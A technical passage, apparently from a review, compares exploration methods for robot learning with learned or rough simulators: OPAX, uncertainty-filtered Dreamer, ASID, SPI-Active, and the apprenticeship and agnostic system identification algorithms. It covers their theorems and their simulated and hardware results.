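The factor β sets how many standard deviations count as plausible. OPAX can use η to move each imagined state anywhere within that range, and it chooses η to maximize total information gain. Suppose the table has an unexplored rough patch at 60 cm and the robot may push the puck twice. For a 5 N push, the mean prediction is 50 cm and the standard deviation is 3.8 cm, so with β = 3 the plausible range extends to 61.4 cm. OPAX would plan as if the first push could land the puck on the patch, where a second push would be informative. A planner using the mean would expect the puck to stop 10 cm short of the patch.

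If the real dynamics lie within the plausible range, the optimistic plan is predicted to yield at least as much information as the best plan made with full knowledge of the system. The real rollout may yield less, but it can depart from the plan only where σ is large, and data from a failed attempt there are still informative. The convergence proof uses this argument.

The theorem applies to Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an outcome from its similarity to recorded cases and report a variance with each prediction. After N episodes of T steps each, consider whichever policy would meet the most epistemic variance. With high probability, the largest variance along its rollout is on average at most

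C β_N T^1.5 √(γ_N / N),

where C is a constant and γ_N is the most information that N episodes could provide about the dynamics. If β_N and γ_N stayed fixed, four times as many episodes would halve the bound. In fact both can grow. For common smooth models γ_N grows only like a power of log N, and the uncertainty then falls to zero at every state and action that the allowed policies can reach within T steps.

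These assumptions are strong. The true dynamics must belong to the engineer's chosen function class and have limited complexity. The noise must be independent from step to step and Gaussian with constant variance. If the noise is less regular, the guarantee requires smoother dynamics and the bound contains β_N^T, which is enormous for long rollouts. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues prove a weaker result that assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the model's mean prediction everywhere at once. Singh's ANYmal ensemble, whose disagreement greatly understated its errors, would need a large β to count as calibrated.

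The OPAX experiments, all in simulation, covered systems from a pendulum to a robot arm with four blocks, whose state has 58 numbers. They compared OPAX with H-UCRL, an optimistic method that explores for a single task. OPAX's simulators worked as well as H-UCRL's on that task and far better on tasks that H-UCRL had not trained for. Optimism itself made little difference, so its main benefit so far is the theorem. On the pendulum, all the methods that sought uncertainty did well with Gaussian processes, and OPAX was only slightly ahead with neural ensembles.

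The theorem also covers every reachable state, including states where the robot is lying on the floor. OPAX has no term for damage. ActSafe, a later method, addresses this by adding safety constraints.

### Rewarding the boundary and discarding what lies beyond

When the same imagined rollouts are also used to train the policy on the task, a bonus for disagreement draws them towards states where the predicted rewards are least reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore add the disagreement of five small networks to the task reward and also use it to decide which imagined rollouts the policy may learn from. Their method is otherwise DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer.

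A single cut-off for all steps would not work well, because uncertainty normally rises as an imagined rollout gets longer. Liu and colleagues observed this on all four of their benchmarks. They keep a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the uncertainty at each imagined step t, and flag a state if

u > μₜ + β σₜ, with β = 2.

This β is a setting of the filter and is unrelated to OPAX's β. Suppose the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.3 at step 5, and 2.0 and 0.5 at step 10. An uncertainty of 2.5 is then above the limit of 1.6 at step 5 but below the limit of 3.0 at step 10. The method drops a rollout when at least a quarter of its states are flagged, which means at least four states in a 16-step rollout.

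A rollout that approaches the boundary gradually, or crosses it for a step or two, therefore stays in the training data and earns the bonus, while one that spends several steps far beyond the boundary is usually discarded. Pooling the statistics across steps, instead of computing them separately for each step, gave worse results.

The main test was motorway driving from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator that stood in for the real system. After 100,000 steps, the averages over five seeds were:

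| | DreamerV3 | HarmonyDream | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode reward | 375 | 413 | 476 |
| Distance (m) | 391 | 426 | 502 |
| Crash intensity | 2,449 | 3,128 | 3,064 |
| Average braking | 1.29% | 0.87% | 0.42% |

HarmonyDream, another modification of Dreamer, was the strongest rival on reward. The new method's cars drove 28% farther than DreamerV3's, with 25% higher crash intensity. Crash intensity per metre was therefore about equal, at 6.1 for the new method and 6.3 for DreamerV3. The policy got better at the task without becoming noticeably safer per metre. Liu and colleagues read the lower braking as a sign of more stable control, but given these crash figures, it is not evidence of safety.

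Removing either the bonus or the filter lowered performance on CARLA, though either one alone still beat DreamerV3. Five networks did better than three, and using seven or ten added little improvement. Training each network on a different random sample of the data made no clear difference, so different initial weights were apparently enough to make them disagree.

The method also scored highest on four of six robot-control tasks and four of five Atari games, and it did better than the methods it was compared with in two sizes of a maze that tests memory. Liu and colleagues chose the control tasks and the games because DreamerV3 was weak on them, so the average gain elsewhere is probably smaller.

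The filter has two limits that matter for real deployments. Unlike MOReL's penalty, dropping a rollout does not train the policy to avoid the unknown region, so the policy can still take the same actions in the real system. The filter also judges rollouts relative to a running mean for each step. If most rollouts go far beyond the boundary by step 10, the mean for that step rises and the filter keeps them.

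### Starting from a log

MAX, Plan2Explore, Ready Policy One, OPAX and the method of Liu and colleagues all learn online, from scratch or from a little random data. In all five papers the "real" system was a simulation, which could simply be reset after a fall or a crash. Some evidence does come from hardware, as Shyam and colleagues note that Pathak and colleagues also used ensemble disagreement to explore with a real robot.

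A log removes the need for the random phase. If it contains 200 seconds of walking, imagined rollouts can start from a walking robot and reach the model boundary within a few steps. However, Ball (2023) warns in *Effective offline training and efficient online adaptation* that pre-training a policy with offline reinforcement learning is often a harmful starting point for later online learning. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the simulator and training a new exploration policy in it.

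Refits also become rare. OPAX refits its model after every episode, so the next policy uses the latest data. If the engineer has one deployment of 100 episodes, the same policy runs in all of them, even if three were enough to resolve the model disagreement it was trained to seek. Stopping early would at least avoid running the other 97. Another remedy is to deploy several policies trained to visit different places, as in CASCADE, a method in Ball's thesis.

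Keeping the simulator frozen between refits also allows a new kind of model exploitation. During long training, the policy searches for the simulated states where the models disagree most, which may be states no real robot can enter, such as one with a foot below the floor. On the real system, it then collects whatever data it encounters while trying to reach them. This mistake can waste a whole deployment, whereas an online learner would lose only an episode. The filter of Liu and colleagues should help, though with a narrow log a fixed threshold like MOReL's may be safer than a running mean.

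Which states have a high bonus depends on what is missing from the log. The ANYmal log contains no falls, so an exploration policy trained on disagreement alone might well make the robot fall. Data from those falls would have some value, since Li and colleagues blamed a shortage of failures for the poor results of their mostly real training mixture. But the bonus does not weigh that value against damage to the robot, such as a broken leg. If all the models miss a hazard in the same way, as with the slick patch on the puck's table, there is no bonus for reaching it, so the policy would find it only by accident.

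## The view that a rough simulator should teach exploration, not the task

A simulator can be too inaccurate to teach a robot a task but still good enough to teach it how to gather data for that task. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that must hit a ball of unknown mass to a particular spot. The right force depends on the mass, so a task policy trained in simulation without knowing it will almost certainly miss. But nearly any contact reveals the mass, so an exploration policy only has to hit the ball in some direction, which works for light and heavy balls alike. An engineer can train that policy in the rough simulator, run it on the real arm and use the data to prepare a policy for the task.

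Methods that reward disagreement also deploy policies that need not do the task. This view adds that a policy can explore well despite simulator errors that would make it fail at the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues formalize this claim as a theorem.

### Where random actions are too slow

A common practice is to deploy the task policy from the simulator and occasionally replace its action with a random one, in case that works better. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with the horizon H. In their setting, the simulator and the real system share the same states, actions, rewards and starting state, and their next-state probabilities differ by at most e in total variation.

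The proof uses a kind of combination lock. The robot starts in state 1 and has two actions, stay and leave. Leaving takes it to state 2, from which it cannot return, and gives a reward of slightly more than 1/2. If the robot stays until the second-to-last step, it faces a final choice between the two actions, each of which leads to a reward of 1 with some probability. In the simulator both probabilities are 1/2, so the best policy is to leave at once. In the real system one action has probability 1/2 + e and the other 1/2 − e. The best policy is then to stay and choose the better action, but the robot can learn which action is better only from trials at the final choice.

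A robot that mixes random actions into the simulator's policy hardly ever gets that far. If it has to stay 20 times in a row and picks every action at random, it succeeds about once in a million episodes. If only a tenth of its actions are random, it stays with probability 0.05 at each step and succeeds about once in 10²⁶ episodes. However the engineer analyses the data, the final policy loses at least e/32 on average in one of the two possible real systems unless the number of episodes is at least proportional to 2^H. A learner that has no simulator, and follows its current best guess with some random actions added, can need a number of episodes proportional to 2^(H/2).

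Both results concern undirected exploration only, so they do not apply to methods such as MAX that plan where to explore.

### Transferring the exploration policy

In the lock, the simulator is exactly right until the final choice, so a policy trained in it to reach that choice will also reach it every time in the real system. The robot then only has to repeat the experiment. With e = 0.05, a few hundred trials are enough to tell a 55% chance from a 45% one.

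In the general algorithm, the engineer first uses the simulator to train, for each step h, a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation possible at that step. In each real episode, the robot follows one of these policies, chosen at random, up to the step it was trained for, and then acts randomly. After half of the real episodes, the engineer fits a value function to the data by least squares, working backwards from the last step. The target for each recorded action is its reward plus the highest fitted value at the next state. The new task policy always takes the action with the highest fitted value. The engineer uses the remaining episodes to compare it with the policy that does best in the simulator, and keeps whichever earns more reward. Unlike in the usual loop, the engineer never uses the real data to refit the simulator.

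The theorem has a condition on the simulator's error:

e ≤ λ / (64 d H A³)

If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − p the final policy's value is within α of the best possible, after a number of real episodes proportional to

(d² H¹⁶ / α⁸) × log(H N / p).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lock |
|---|---|---|
| e | Largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, in total variation | Must be at most 1/(8192 H) |
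| H | Steps in an episode | Any number |
| A | Number of available actions | 2 |
| d | Number of features that determine the next-state probabilities | 4 |
| λ | How well some policy can cover the hardest feature to reach in the simulator | 1/4 |
| α | Acceptable loss of value | The engineer's choice |
| p | Acceptable chance of failure | The engineer's choice |
| N | Number of candidate value functions | log N grows no faster than H |

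The features are d numbers attached to each state and action, written φ(s, a). The next-state probabilities must be a linear function of such numbers both in the simulator and in the real system, though the engineer needs to know only the simulator's features. The lock has one feature for each combination of state and action, which makes four. To find λ, take the average of the matrix φφᵀ under the policy that covers the features best. Its smallest eigenvalue, at the worst step, is λ. When every combination has its own feature, this eigenvalue is the probability of the least-visited combination, so it cannot exceed 1/4 in the lock. (This λ has nothing to do with MOPO's penalty weight.)

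With exploration policies, the condition on e does not depend on the target accuracy α, so the same simulator works for any α. A smaller α requires only more real episodes. With direct transfer, the simulation lemma guarantees a loss of at most α only if e ≤ α/(2H²), so guaranteeing a tenth of the loss requires a simulator ten times as accurate.

### Why random actions must follow

Each episode ends with random actions, even though random actions caused the trouble in the lock, because exploration policies alone are not enough. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any e up to 1/2, a simulator, two possible real systems and a policy that covers the simulator's features thoroughly at every step. No amount of data from that policy brings the loss below e in both real systems.

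A simulator can closely match the real system's probabilities and still lack some of its features. Suppose that pushing a box on its left side and pushing it on its right side have identical effects in the simulator. A policy that only pushes on the left then covers everything in the simulator. But if pushing on the right opens a latch 1% of the time in the real system, that policy will never collect data about the latch.

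Random actions can fill such gaps with little data because the gaps are short. A real state is poorly covered if the exploration policies hardly ever reach situations like it. The proof shows that from any state, under any action, the next state is poorly covered with probability at most ξ. The chance of being in poorly covered states for k steps in a row is then at most about ξ^k, which soon becomes negligible as k grows. Nearly everything worth reaching is therefore within a few steps of a well-covered state, and k random actions match a given sequence with probability 1/A^k, where A is the number of available actions.

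The condition on e makes ξ at most 1/A, which leads to the A³. With two actions, ξ is at most 1/2, so the chance of ten poorly covered steps in a row is below one in a thousand. Ten random actions match the right sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, regardless of the episode's length. Without exploration policies, the random sequence in the lock had to be as long as the episode.

### How much the theorem guarantees

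The condition on e is so strict that direct transfer already does well whenever it holds. Inserting the largest permitted e into the simulation lemma gives a loss of at most

2H²e = Hλ / (32 d A³),

which is H/4096 with the lock's values. Since λ cannot exceed 1/d, the loss is at most 1/1024 of the largest total reward for any system with at least two features and two actions. The exponential saving therefore concerns the last 0.1% of the possible reward. That can still matter in a task where even the best policy rarely earns anything, but it is far from the case of a robot whose task policy fails outright.

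The number of episodes is also enormous. In the lock with H = 10, exploration is needed only for α below 10/4096, where d²H¹⁶/α⁸ is at least about 10³⁸, before the constant and the logarithm. The formula is smaller than 2^H only when H exceeds about 160. Doubling H at a fixed α multiplies the number of episodes by 65,536, and halving α multiplies it by 256.

These exponents come from multiplying worst-case factors. The proof includes a factor of dH²/(αe) for states that the exploration policies rarely reach, H²/α for relying on random actions to find the right sequence, and H²/α for errors in the fitted values. The number of episodes grows with the square of their product, d²H¹²/(α⁶e²). The 1/e² then becomes H⁴/α², because if e were much smaller, direct transfer would be accurate enough. An upper bound of this kind can be far above the number of episodes actually needed, as it clearly is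 in the lock example.

Continuous actions are a bigger obstacle. Even with only three choices for each joint, a robot with twelve joints has A = 531,441, so A³ is about 10¹⁷ and no simulator could meet the condition. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary. For robots, the theorem is best read as a proof that a simulator can be good enough to teach exploration even if it can't produce a near-optimal task policy. Whether the approach works in practice has to be shown by experiments.

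### Six runs with a real puck

Wagenmaker and colleagues first ran their algorithm on a version of the lock. The algorithm found the best policy quickly, while direct transfer and learning without a simulator did not find it in the time allowed.

For robots they use a simpler recipe. They train several policies in the simulator, together with a classifier that predicts from a state which policy produced it. Each policy's reward combines the task reward with a bonus for being easy to recognise, which pushes the policies towards different states. They then run these policies on the real robot and train the task policy on the resulting data with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that can learn from data collected by other policies. Because their reward includes the task reward, the exploration policies are a varied set of rough attempts at the task.

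Two experiments used a modified simulator in place of the real system. In one, a robot arm had to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and the modified simulator had different action limits and a different control frequency. The transferred task policy never touched the ball, so the algorithm had no reward to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the algorithm to learn the task. In the other, an arm had to hammer in a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the training range. Direct transfer of the task policy led to some learning, but it was slower and had a much lower final success rate than transferring the exploration policies.

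The hardware test used a Franka arm that had to push a 75 mm-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, varying the table's friction and adding noise to the observations. Policies trained in this simulator could not do the task on the real arm. The researchers then trained on real data in two ways, six times each. With data from the exploration policies, the arm learned to push the puck to the edge in all six runs. When the arm instead collected data with the simulator's task policy and kept adjusting that policy, it failed in all six. The exploration policies made the puck move more often, which gave the learning algorithm more useful data.

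A difference of six to none is very unlikely to be luck, but it comes from one task. It also shows the benefit of a diverse set of attempts over a single attempt, but not how well a policy trained purely to explore would have done.

### ASID: exploring to measure parameters

ASID uses the real data to correct the simulator. It assumes that the simulator's equations are right and that only certain parameters θ, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, are unknown. Under this assumption, some value of θ reproduces the real system.

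*Fisher information* measures how much data reveal about θ. Suppose the next state is f_θ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The information from an episode is then

I(θ, π) = (1/σ²) × E[ sum over steps of ∇f_θ(s, a) ∇f_θ(s, a)ᵀ ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and E is the average over episodes that policy π produces. Information is high where a small change in a parameter would visibly change the next state. The Cramér–Rao bound connects this to accuracy. After T episodes, no unbiased estimate of θ can have a mean squared error below tr(I⁻¹)/T, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

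In the puck example, suppose distance is proportional to the force F, with an unknown constant θ in centimetres per newton, and the stopping point varies from push to push with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The derivative of distance with respect to θ is F, so one push gives Fisher information F²/4 about θ. That is 1 for a 2 N push, 6.25 for 5 N and 16 for 8 N. The standard error of θ from one push can therefore be no smaller than 1, 0.4 and 0.25 cm per newton, respectively.

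With several parameters, the trace of the inverse penalises a policy that neglects one of them. If a policy yields information of 100 about mass and 0.01 about friction, and the two do not interact, the trace is 0.01 + 100, or about 100. A policy that yields 2 about each has a trace of 1. ASID therefore looks for the policy that makes this trace smallest. The information depends on the true θ, which the engineer doesn't know, so ASID averages over a range of plausible parameters q:

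exploration policy = the π that minimises E_{θ∼q}[ tr(I(θ, π)⁻¹) ].

Memmel and colleagues estimate the derivatives by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the simulator, and they train the exploration policy with PPO. The robot runs this policy for a single real episode. A search program then replays the same actions in the simulator under many parameter values and keeps the values that best reproduce the recorded motion. The team trains the task policy in the corrected simulator and deploys it without further training.

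In one of ASID's simulated tests, a ball could roll over grass, sand and gravel, each with its own friction. ASID's exploration policy learned to send the ball onto all three surfaces, whereas an earlier method for exploring parameters mostly left it on the one where it started. In a test of striking a ball to a target, ASID succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 11% for random exploration. ASID's success rate also fell to 11% when a neural network estimated the parameters instead of the search program, so informative data were of little use in this test without a good way of fitting the simulator to them.

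Two tests used a real Franka arm. In the first, the arm pushed an unevenly weighted rod around to find out where its weight lay, then had to balance it on a ledge. In the second, a version of table shuffleboard, the arm had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board whose friction changed slightly with every shot. The baseline was *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy across simulators with many different parameter values and collects no real data.

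| Task | ASID | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rod, weight to the left | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rod, weight in the middle | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rod, weight to the right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rod, total | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Shuffleboard, near zone | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Shuffleboard, far zone | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Shuffleboard, total | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rod result is convincing. The shuffleboard result is weaker, since two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large in ASID's favour about 9% of the time. In both tests, ASID had a real episode to learn from and the method it was compared with had none. The tests show that a little real data helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the data well, because only the simulated tests included random exploration as a comparison.

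### What the known equations contribute

ASID can work with one episode because the engineer has supplied nearly all of the simulator in advance. If distance is proportional to force, sixteen pushes at 2 N give as much information about θ as one push at 8 N. They predict the distance of an 8 N push to within about 2 cm, so the robot never has to risk the hard push. The five learned models in the earlier example don't share such an equation, so gentle pushes may do little to improve their predictions at 8 N.

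The same assumption makes ASID fragile. On the table with the slick patch, no value of θ makes the simulator's equations match the true system. Sixteen gentle pushes would still give a precise estimate of θ, and the simulator would still predict that the puck stops safely after a 5 N push, when it would actually go over the edge. Fisher information does not measure errors in the equations themselves.

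Memmel and colleagues compared their exploration method, ASID, with MAX in a scene with one ball of unknown friction and three other balls. ASID's policy went to the ball with unknown friction, while MAX partly explored the other three because their movements were also new to its learned models. But the engineer had specified which ball's friction was unknown for ASID, whereas MAX had to learn how everything in the scene moved.

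### Choosing commands for a legged robot

A legged robot's most informative movements may be violent. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* that training a policy directly to maximise Fisher information can produce erratic behaviour. Their method, SPI-Active, keeps a walking policy that already works and optimises only the commands it receives, such as speed and gait.

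The robot first walks and jumps under hand-chosen commands, and a search program uses the recorded data to estimate the body's mass, centre of mass and inertia, along with parameters for how the motors lose torque under heavy load. A second search finds the command sequence that minimises the trace of the inverse information matrix at those estimates. The robot then carries out these commands, and the new data are used to refine the estimates.

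Sobanbabu and colleagues tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a 4.7 kg load equal to about a third of its weight. They trained task policies in each version of the simulator and ran them on the robot. These are the errors relative to a policy from the uncorrected simulator:

| Task | Wider domain randomisation | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
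| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Much of the improvement in the first three tasks came before any optimised exploration. The second stage helped in all four, though it also added data. For the forward jump, Sobanbabu and colleagues also ran a second stage with random commands, a comparison missing from ASID's hardware tests. The optimised commands led to a smaller error, 3.6 cm on a jump of 85 cm. This is the most direct evidence from a real robot that choosing the data well matters, although it covers only one task.

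The optimised commands made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits, including pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. On a Go2, the walking policy could handle these motions. The experiments on the humanoid Unitree G1 used only the first stage, and the paper describes the second as a challenge on that robot because of its complexity and the safety risk.

### When the simulator comes from a log

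Wagenmaker and colleagues, ASID and SPI-Active all used hand-built simulators, so the equations still apply on a route that no robot has taken. In the lock, exploration policies worked because the simulator was correct all the way to the final choice. If the log came from a controller that always left at the first step, a learned simulator would have no data on staying, and its predictions about the rest of the route would be guesses. Like the simulation lemma, the theorem needs an e that no log can guarantee.

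ASID's criterion does not directly apply to a neural network simulator either, because different weights can often produce identical predictions. When they do, no data can determine the weights, and the information matrix has no inverse. An engineer would have to measure uncertainty in the predictions instead, which again means using ensemble disagreement.

Memmel and colleagues trained a small neural network on 30 recorded episodes to see whether it could replace their simulator. On episodes unlike its training data, the network predicted that the ball would move when nothing had touched it. An exploration policy trained in that network could learn to wait for the ball to move by itself. Thirty episodes are very few, though, and a network trained on a large log might do much better.

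Plan2Explore and MAX train exploration policies in learned simulators, but they keep refitting the simulator and were tested only on simulated systems. Neither tested whether an exploration policy trained in a simulator fit to one log and then frozen would succeed on a real robot where a task policy from the same simulator fails.

The approach is most promising when the log covers the way to the informative states but not the states themselves. SPI-Active suggests one way to use such a log. If the controller that produced it is still available, the engineer could keep using that controller for balance and use the learned simulator only to choose the commands sent to it. The simulator would then have to predict variations on recorded behaviour instead of an entirely new way of moving.

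Even so, a separate exploration policy is worthwhile only if failed attempts at the task reveal little. In the chopstick example, the task policy never touched the ball, and in the lock example, it left at the first step. But in the example of the ball with unknown mass, the task policy hits the ball too hard or too softly, and a recording of that failed shot would reveal the mass just as well as a deliberate test.

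## The view that task failures will correct the simulator

The simplest version of the loop deploys the task policy with no bonus for exploring. This policy goes where the simulator predicts high reward. If a prediction there is too high, the real rollout earns less than predicted, and the engineer can use the data from it to correct the error. The simulator may have many other errors, but on this view the engineer doesn't need to correct them until they cause a policy to fail.

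This approach needs no estimate of the simulator's uncertainty, so it can expose errors that all the models share, such as the slick patch on the puck's table. A task policy would probably try 8 N first and push the puck off the table. Once the predictions for hard pushes were corrected, 5 N would have the highest predicted reward. The next attempt would reveal the patch, but the puck would fall to the floor again.

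### Demonstrations first, then failures

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee while working on an autonomous helicopter. The best-known guarantees at the time came from E³ and its variants, which deliberately visit poorly modelled states until the simulator is accurate wherever the system can go. For a helicopter, visiting some of those states means crashing. The project's first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring by hand, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and broke the rotor head apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of task policies the team flew had ever jerked the helicopter around like that.

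Their algorithm starts with a teacher, such as a human pilot:

1. The teacher performs the task many times, and the engineer records the rollouts and their average total reward.
2. The engineer fits the simulator to all rollouts recorded so far.
3. The engineer trains a policy whose imagined value is within α/8 of the best possible in that simulator.
4. The policy runs several times on the real system. If its average total reward is within α/2 of the teacher's, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the engineer adds the failed rollouts to the data and returns to step 2.

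The proof shows that every failure exposes an overestimate. Suppose there are enough demonstrations for the simulator to predict the teacher's value to within α/8, and enough trials for each measured average to be within α/16 of the true value. The teacher's policy was available in step 3, so

imagined value of the new policy ≥ imagined value of the teacher − α/8 ≥ real value of the teacher − α/4.

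If the new policy fails its test, then

real value of the new policy < real value of the teacher − 3α/8.

The simulator therefore overestimated the new policy by more than α/8. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if the policy has a reasonable chance of reaching a state and action that the simulator models badly, so running the policy yields data there. In a system with finitely many states and actions, each pair needs only a finite number of visits before its estimate is accurate, so the failures must eventually stop.

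Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, R the largest reward per step and p the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Apart from a much smaller term, the number of rounds is at most

(2048 H⁵ R³ S³ A / α³) × log(64 H² R S³ A / (α p)).

With ten states, two actions, ten steps, R = 1, α = 1 and p = 0.05, the limit is about 8 trillion rounds, after about 17 trillion demonstrations. So the theorem guarantees that the failures end, but an engineer can't use its numbers to estimate how many to expect. Abbeel and Ng prove a similar result for continuous systems whose next state is a linear function of known features of the current state, plus the control input and noise. For these systems, the limit grows as a power of the number of state variables.

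The demonstrations matter because they keep the simulator accurate along at least one good route. Abbeel and Ng point out that even bad demonstrations are enough if they visit the parts of the state space that a good policy uses.

### Errors that no failure reveals

The proof covers only overestimates. If the simulator predicts too little reward for an action, the task policy avoids it, so no deployment produces the data that would correct the prediction.

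Suppose a robot can lift a box with grip A or grip B. Its log contains 100 attempts with grip A and only five with grip B, and the simulator predicts the success rate it finds in the log. Here are two ways in which the few attempts with grip B could mislead it:

| | Grip A | Grip B, overestimated | Grip B, underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the log | 60 of 100 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Predicted success rate | 60% | 80% | 40% |
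| True success rate | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Grip that the task policy uses | | B | A |

The overestimate soon disappears. If the robot makes ten attempts with grip B and four succeed, grip B's record becomes 8 of 15, or 53%, and the next policy uses grip A again. The robot has had about two fewer successes than it would have had with grip A.

The underestimate can last forever. The robot uses grip A and succeeds 60% of the time, exactly as predicted, so nothing in the deployment suggests an error. But it could succeed 80% of the time with the better grip, so it loses about 200 successes in every thousand attempts. Such a log isn't especially rare, since a grip that works 80% of the time will fail in at least three of five attempts about 6% of the time.

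Both outcomes are consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem, because it guarantees performance only relative to the teacher's. If the teacher used grip A, the first policy matches the teacher and the algorithm stops. If the teacher used grip B, the log would contain many attempts with it, so the simulator would be unlikely to underestimate it. Demonstrations therefore protect against underestimating what the teacher did, but not against underestimating anything better. An uncertainty penalty like MOPO's makes the problem worse.

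In this example, a little deliberate exploration is enough. If the robot used grip B in one attempt out of 20, the estimate for grip B would typically overtake the one for grip A after a little over 100 attempts. If grip B were actually worse, six such trials would mean about 1.2 fewer successes. This works only because the choice takes a single step, unlike in the combination lock.

### Keeping a fixed share of exploration data

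Abbeel and Ng also assume that some setting of the simulator's parameters matches the real system exactly. Ross and Bagnell (2012) drop that assumption in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When no setting is exactly right, the fitted simulator is a compromise and tends to be most accurate where there is the most data. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the teacher's share of the data shrinks with every failed deployment. After 50 rounds of equal size, that share is only 2%, and the simulator that best fits all the data may have become inaccurate on the teacher's route.

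Ross and Bagnell instead draw half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed source, which they call the exploration distribution. This source can be the teacher's controller, perhaps with some noise added, so it need not involve seeking out disagreement. Ideally, it covers the states and actions a good policy would use.

Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, discounted as in MOPO's proof, the trained policy's loss relative to the comparison policy is at most

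planning error + γ/(1 − γ)² × (simulator error on the trained policy's route + simulator error on the comparison policy's route).

The planning error is the amount by which the comparison policy beats the trained one inside the simulator. The other errors are average distances in total variation. If the engineer fits the simulator to exploration data alone, the error on the trained policy's route can be enormous, because the policy may go where there are no data. Collecting half the data with that policy limits this error. The exploration data limit the other one, as long as they cover the comparison policy's route. Let c be the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy takes an action in some state and how often the exploration data include it. The loss is then at most

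planning error + 2cγe / (1 − γ)²,

where e is the simulator's average error on the mixed data, and the loss is averaged over all the policies trained so far. With enough rounds, e approaches the error of the best simulator that the engineer's chosen type of model allows. If it stays high, the engineer knows that the type of model is the problem and that more data will not help.

Suppose the exploration data for the box-lifting robot use the two grips in the same proportions as its log. Grip B then makes up 5 of every 105 attempts, so c is 21 for a policy that always uses it. With γ = 0.99, the bound rules out the largest possible loss only if e is below about 0.00024, so it guarantees very little. The mixing still helps, because about 2.4 of the 100 attempts in each round would use grip B, however poor its prediction. Three rounds would usually be enough to correct the underestimate.

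Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter whose state has 21 numbers. The simulator was a linear model, which can only approximate the true dynamics. The helicopter learned to hover with all three exploration distributions they tried, whereas a simulator fitted only to exploration data gave good hovering with just one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved on the initial policy and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert demonstrations after the first round. The methods ranked the same on a second manoeuvre, flying in a circle with the nose pointing at the centre. A practical drawback of the method is that the teacher or the old controller must keep running for half of every round.

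### The same data in another learner

The helicopter results don't show how much a modern neural simulator benefits from its own policy's failures. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this with DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. Eighteen were control tasks (nine tasks, each with camera images and with direct state readings), eight were robot-arm tasks and five were simplified Atari games. On each task they trained three agents, where an agent is a simulator together with the policy trained in it:

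- The *active* agent collects data with its own policy for a million steps and learns as it goes.
- The *passive* agent never adds data of its own. It trains on the active agent's complete log from the start.
- The *tandem* agent trains on exactly the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order. Only its random starting weights are different.

The passive and tandem agents did worse than the active agent on many tasks, despite having the same data. In a maze where a point had to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. Places along its final path appeared in the log a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Passive agents sometimes learned faster at first because their log included successful episodes from the beginning, but their scores could fall later.

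Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. When the active agent's policy exploits a simulator error, the next real episodes contain data about that error. An agent with different starting weights develops a policy that exploits other errors, and the log may have no data on those. Consistent with this, the offline agents predicted high returns from starting states where they earned little. Once such an agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the simulator's poor representation of that state also affects the policy's next action, which can take the agent farther from the data.

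In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's simulator at every training step, so only the policies differed. The gap nearly disappeared on one hopping task, but a large gap remained on a four-legged robot task. Passive agents that trained in a frozen copy of the active agent's final simulator also fell short, to varying degrees. So a simulator that has been corrected by one policy's failures may still mislead another policy. An engineer who retrains a policy from scratch after the last refit should test it on the real system before trusting its score in the simulator.

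### Which data close the gap

Many robot logs consist of skilled demonstrations. To imitate such a log, Chen and colleagues trained passive agents only on the second half of the active agent's data, collected when that agent was already performing well. These passive agents did even worse than those trained on the full log. A sample of the same size drawn from both halves generally worked better, because the early mistakes covered more states. In the maze, however, the first half alone worked best, because the active agent had solved the maze early and the second half was mostly repetition.

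Data from a policy that sought only ensemble disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, had the opposite strengths. Passive agents trained on these data usually did better than the agent that had collected them while also training its own task policy. On some tasks they matched an active agent that had pursued the task from the start. But they scored far lower than that agent on two hard tasks, a running four-legged robot and an arm that picks up and places an object, because much of the data was irrelevant to the task.

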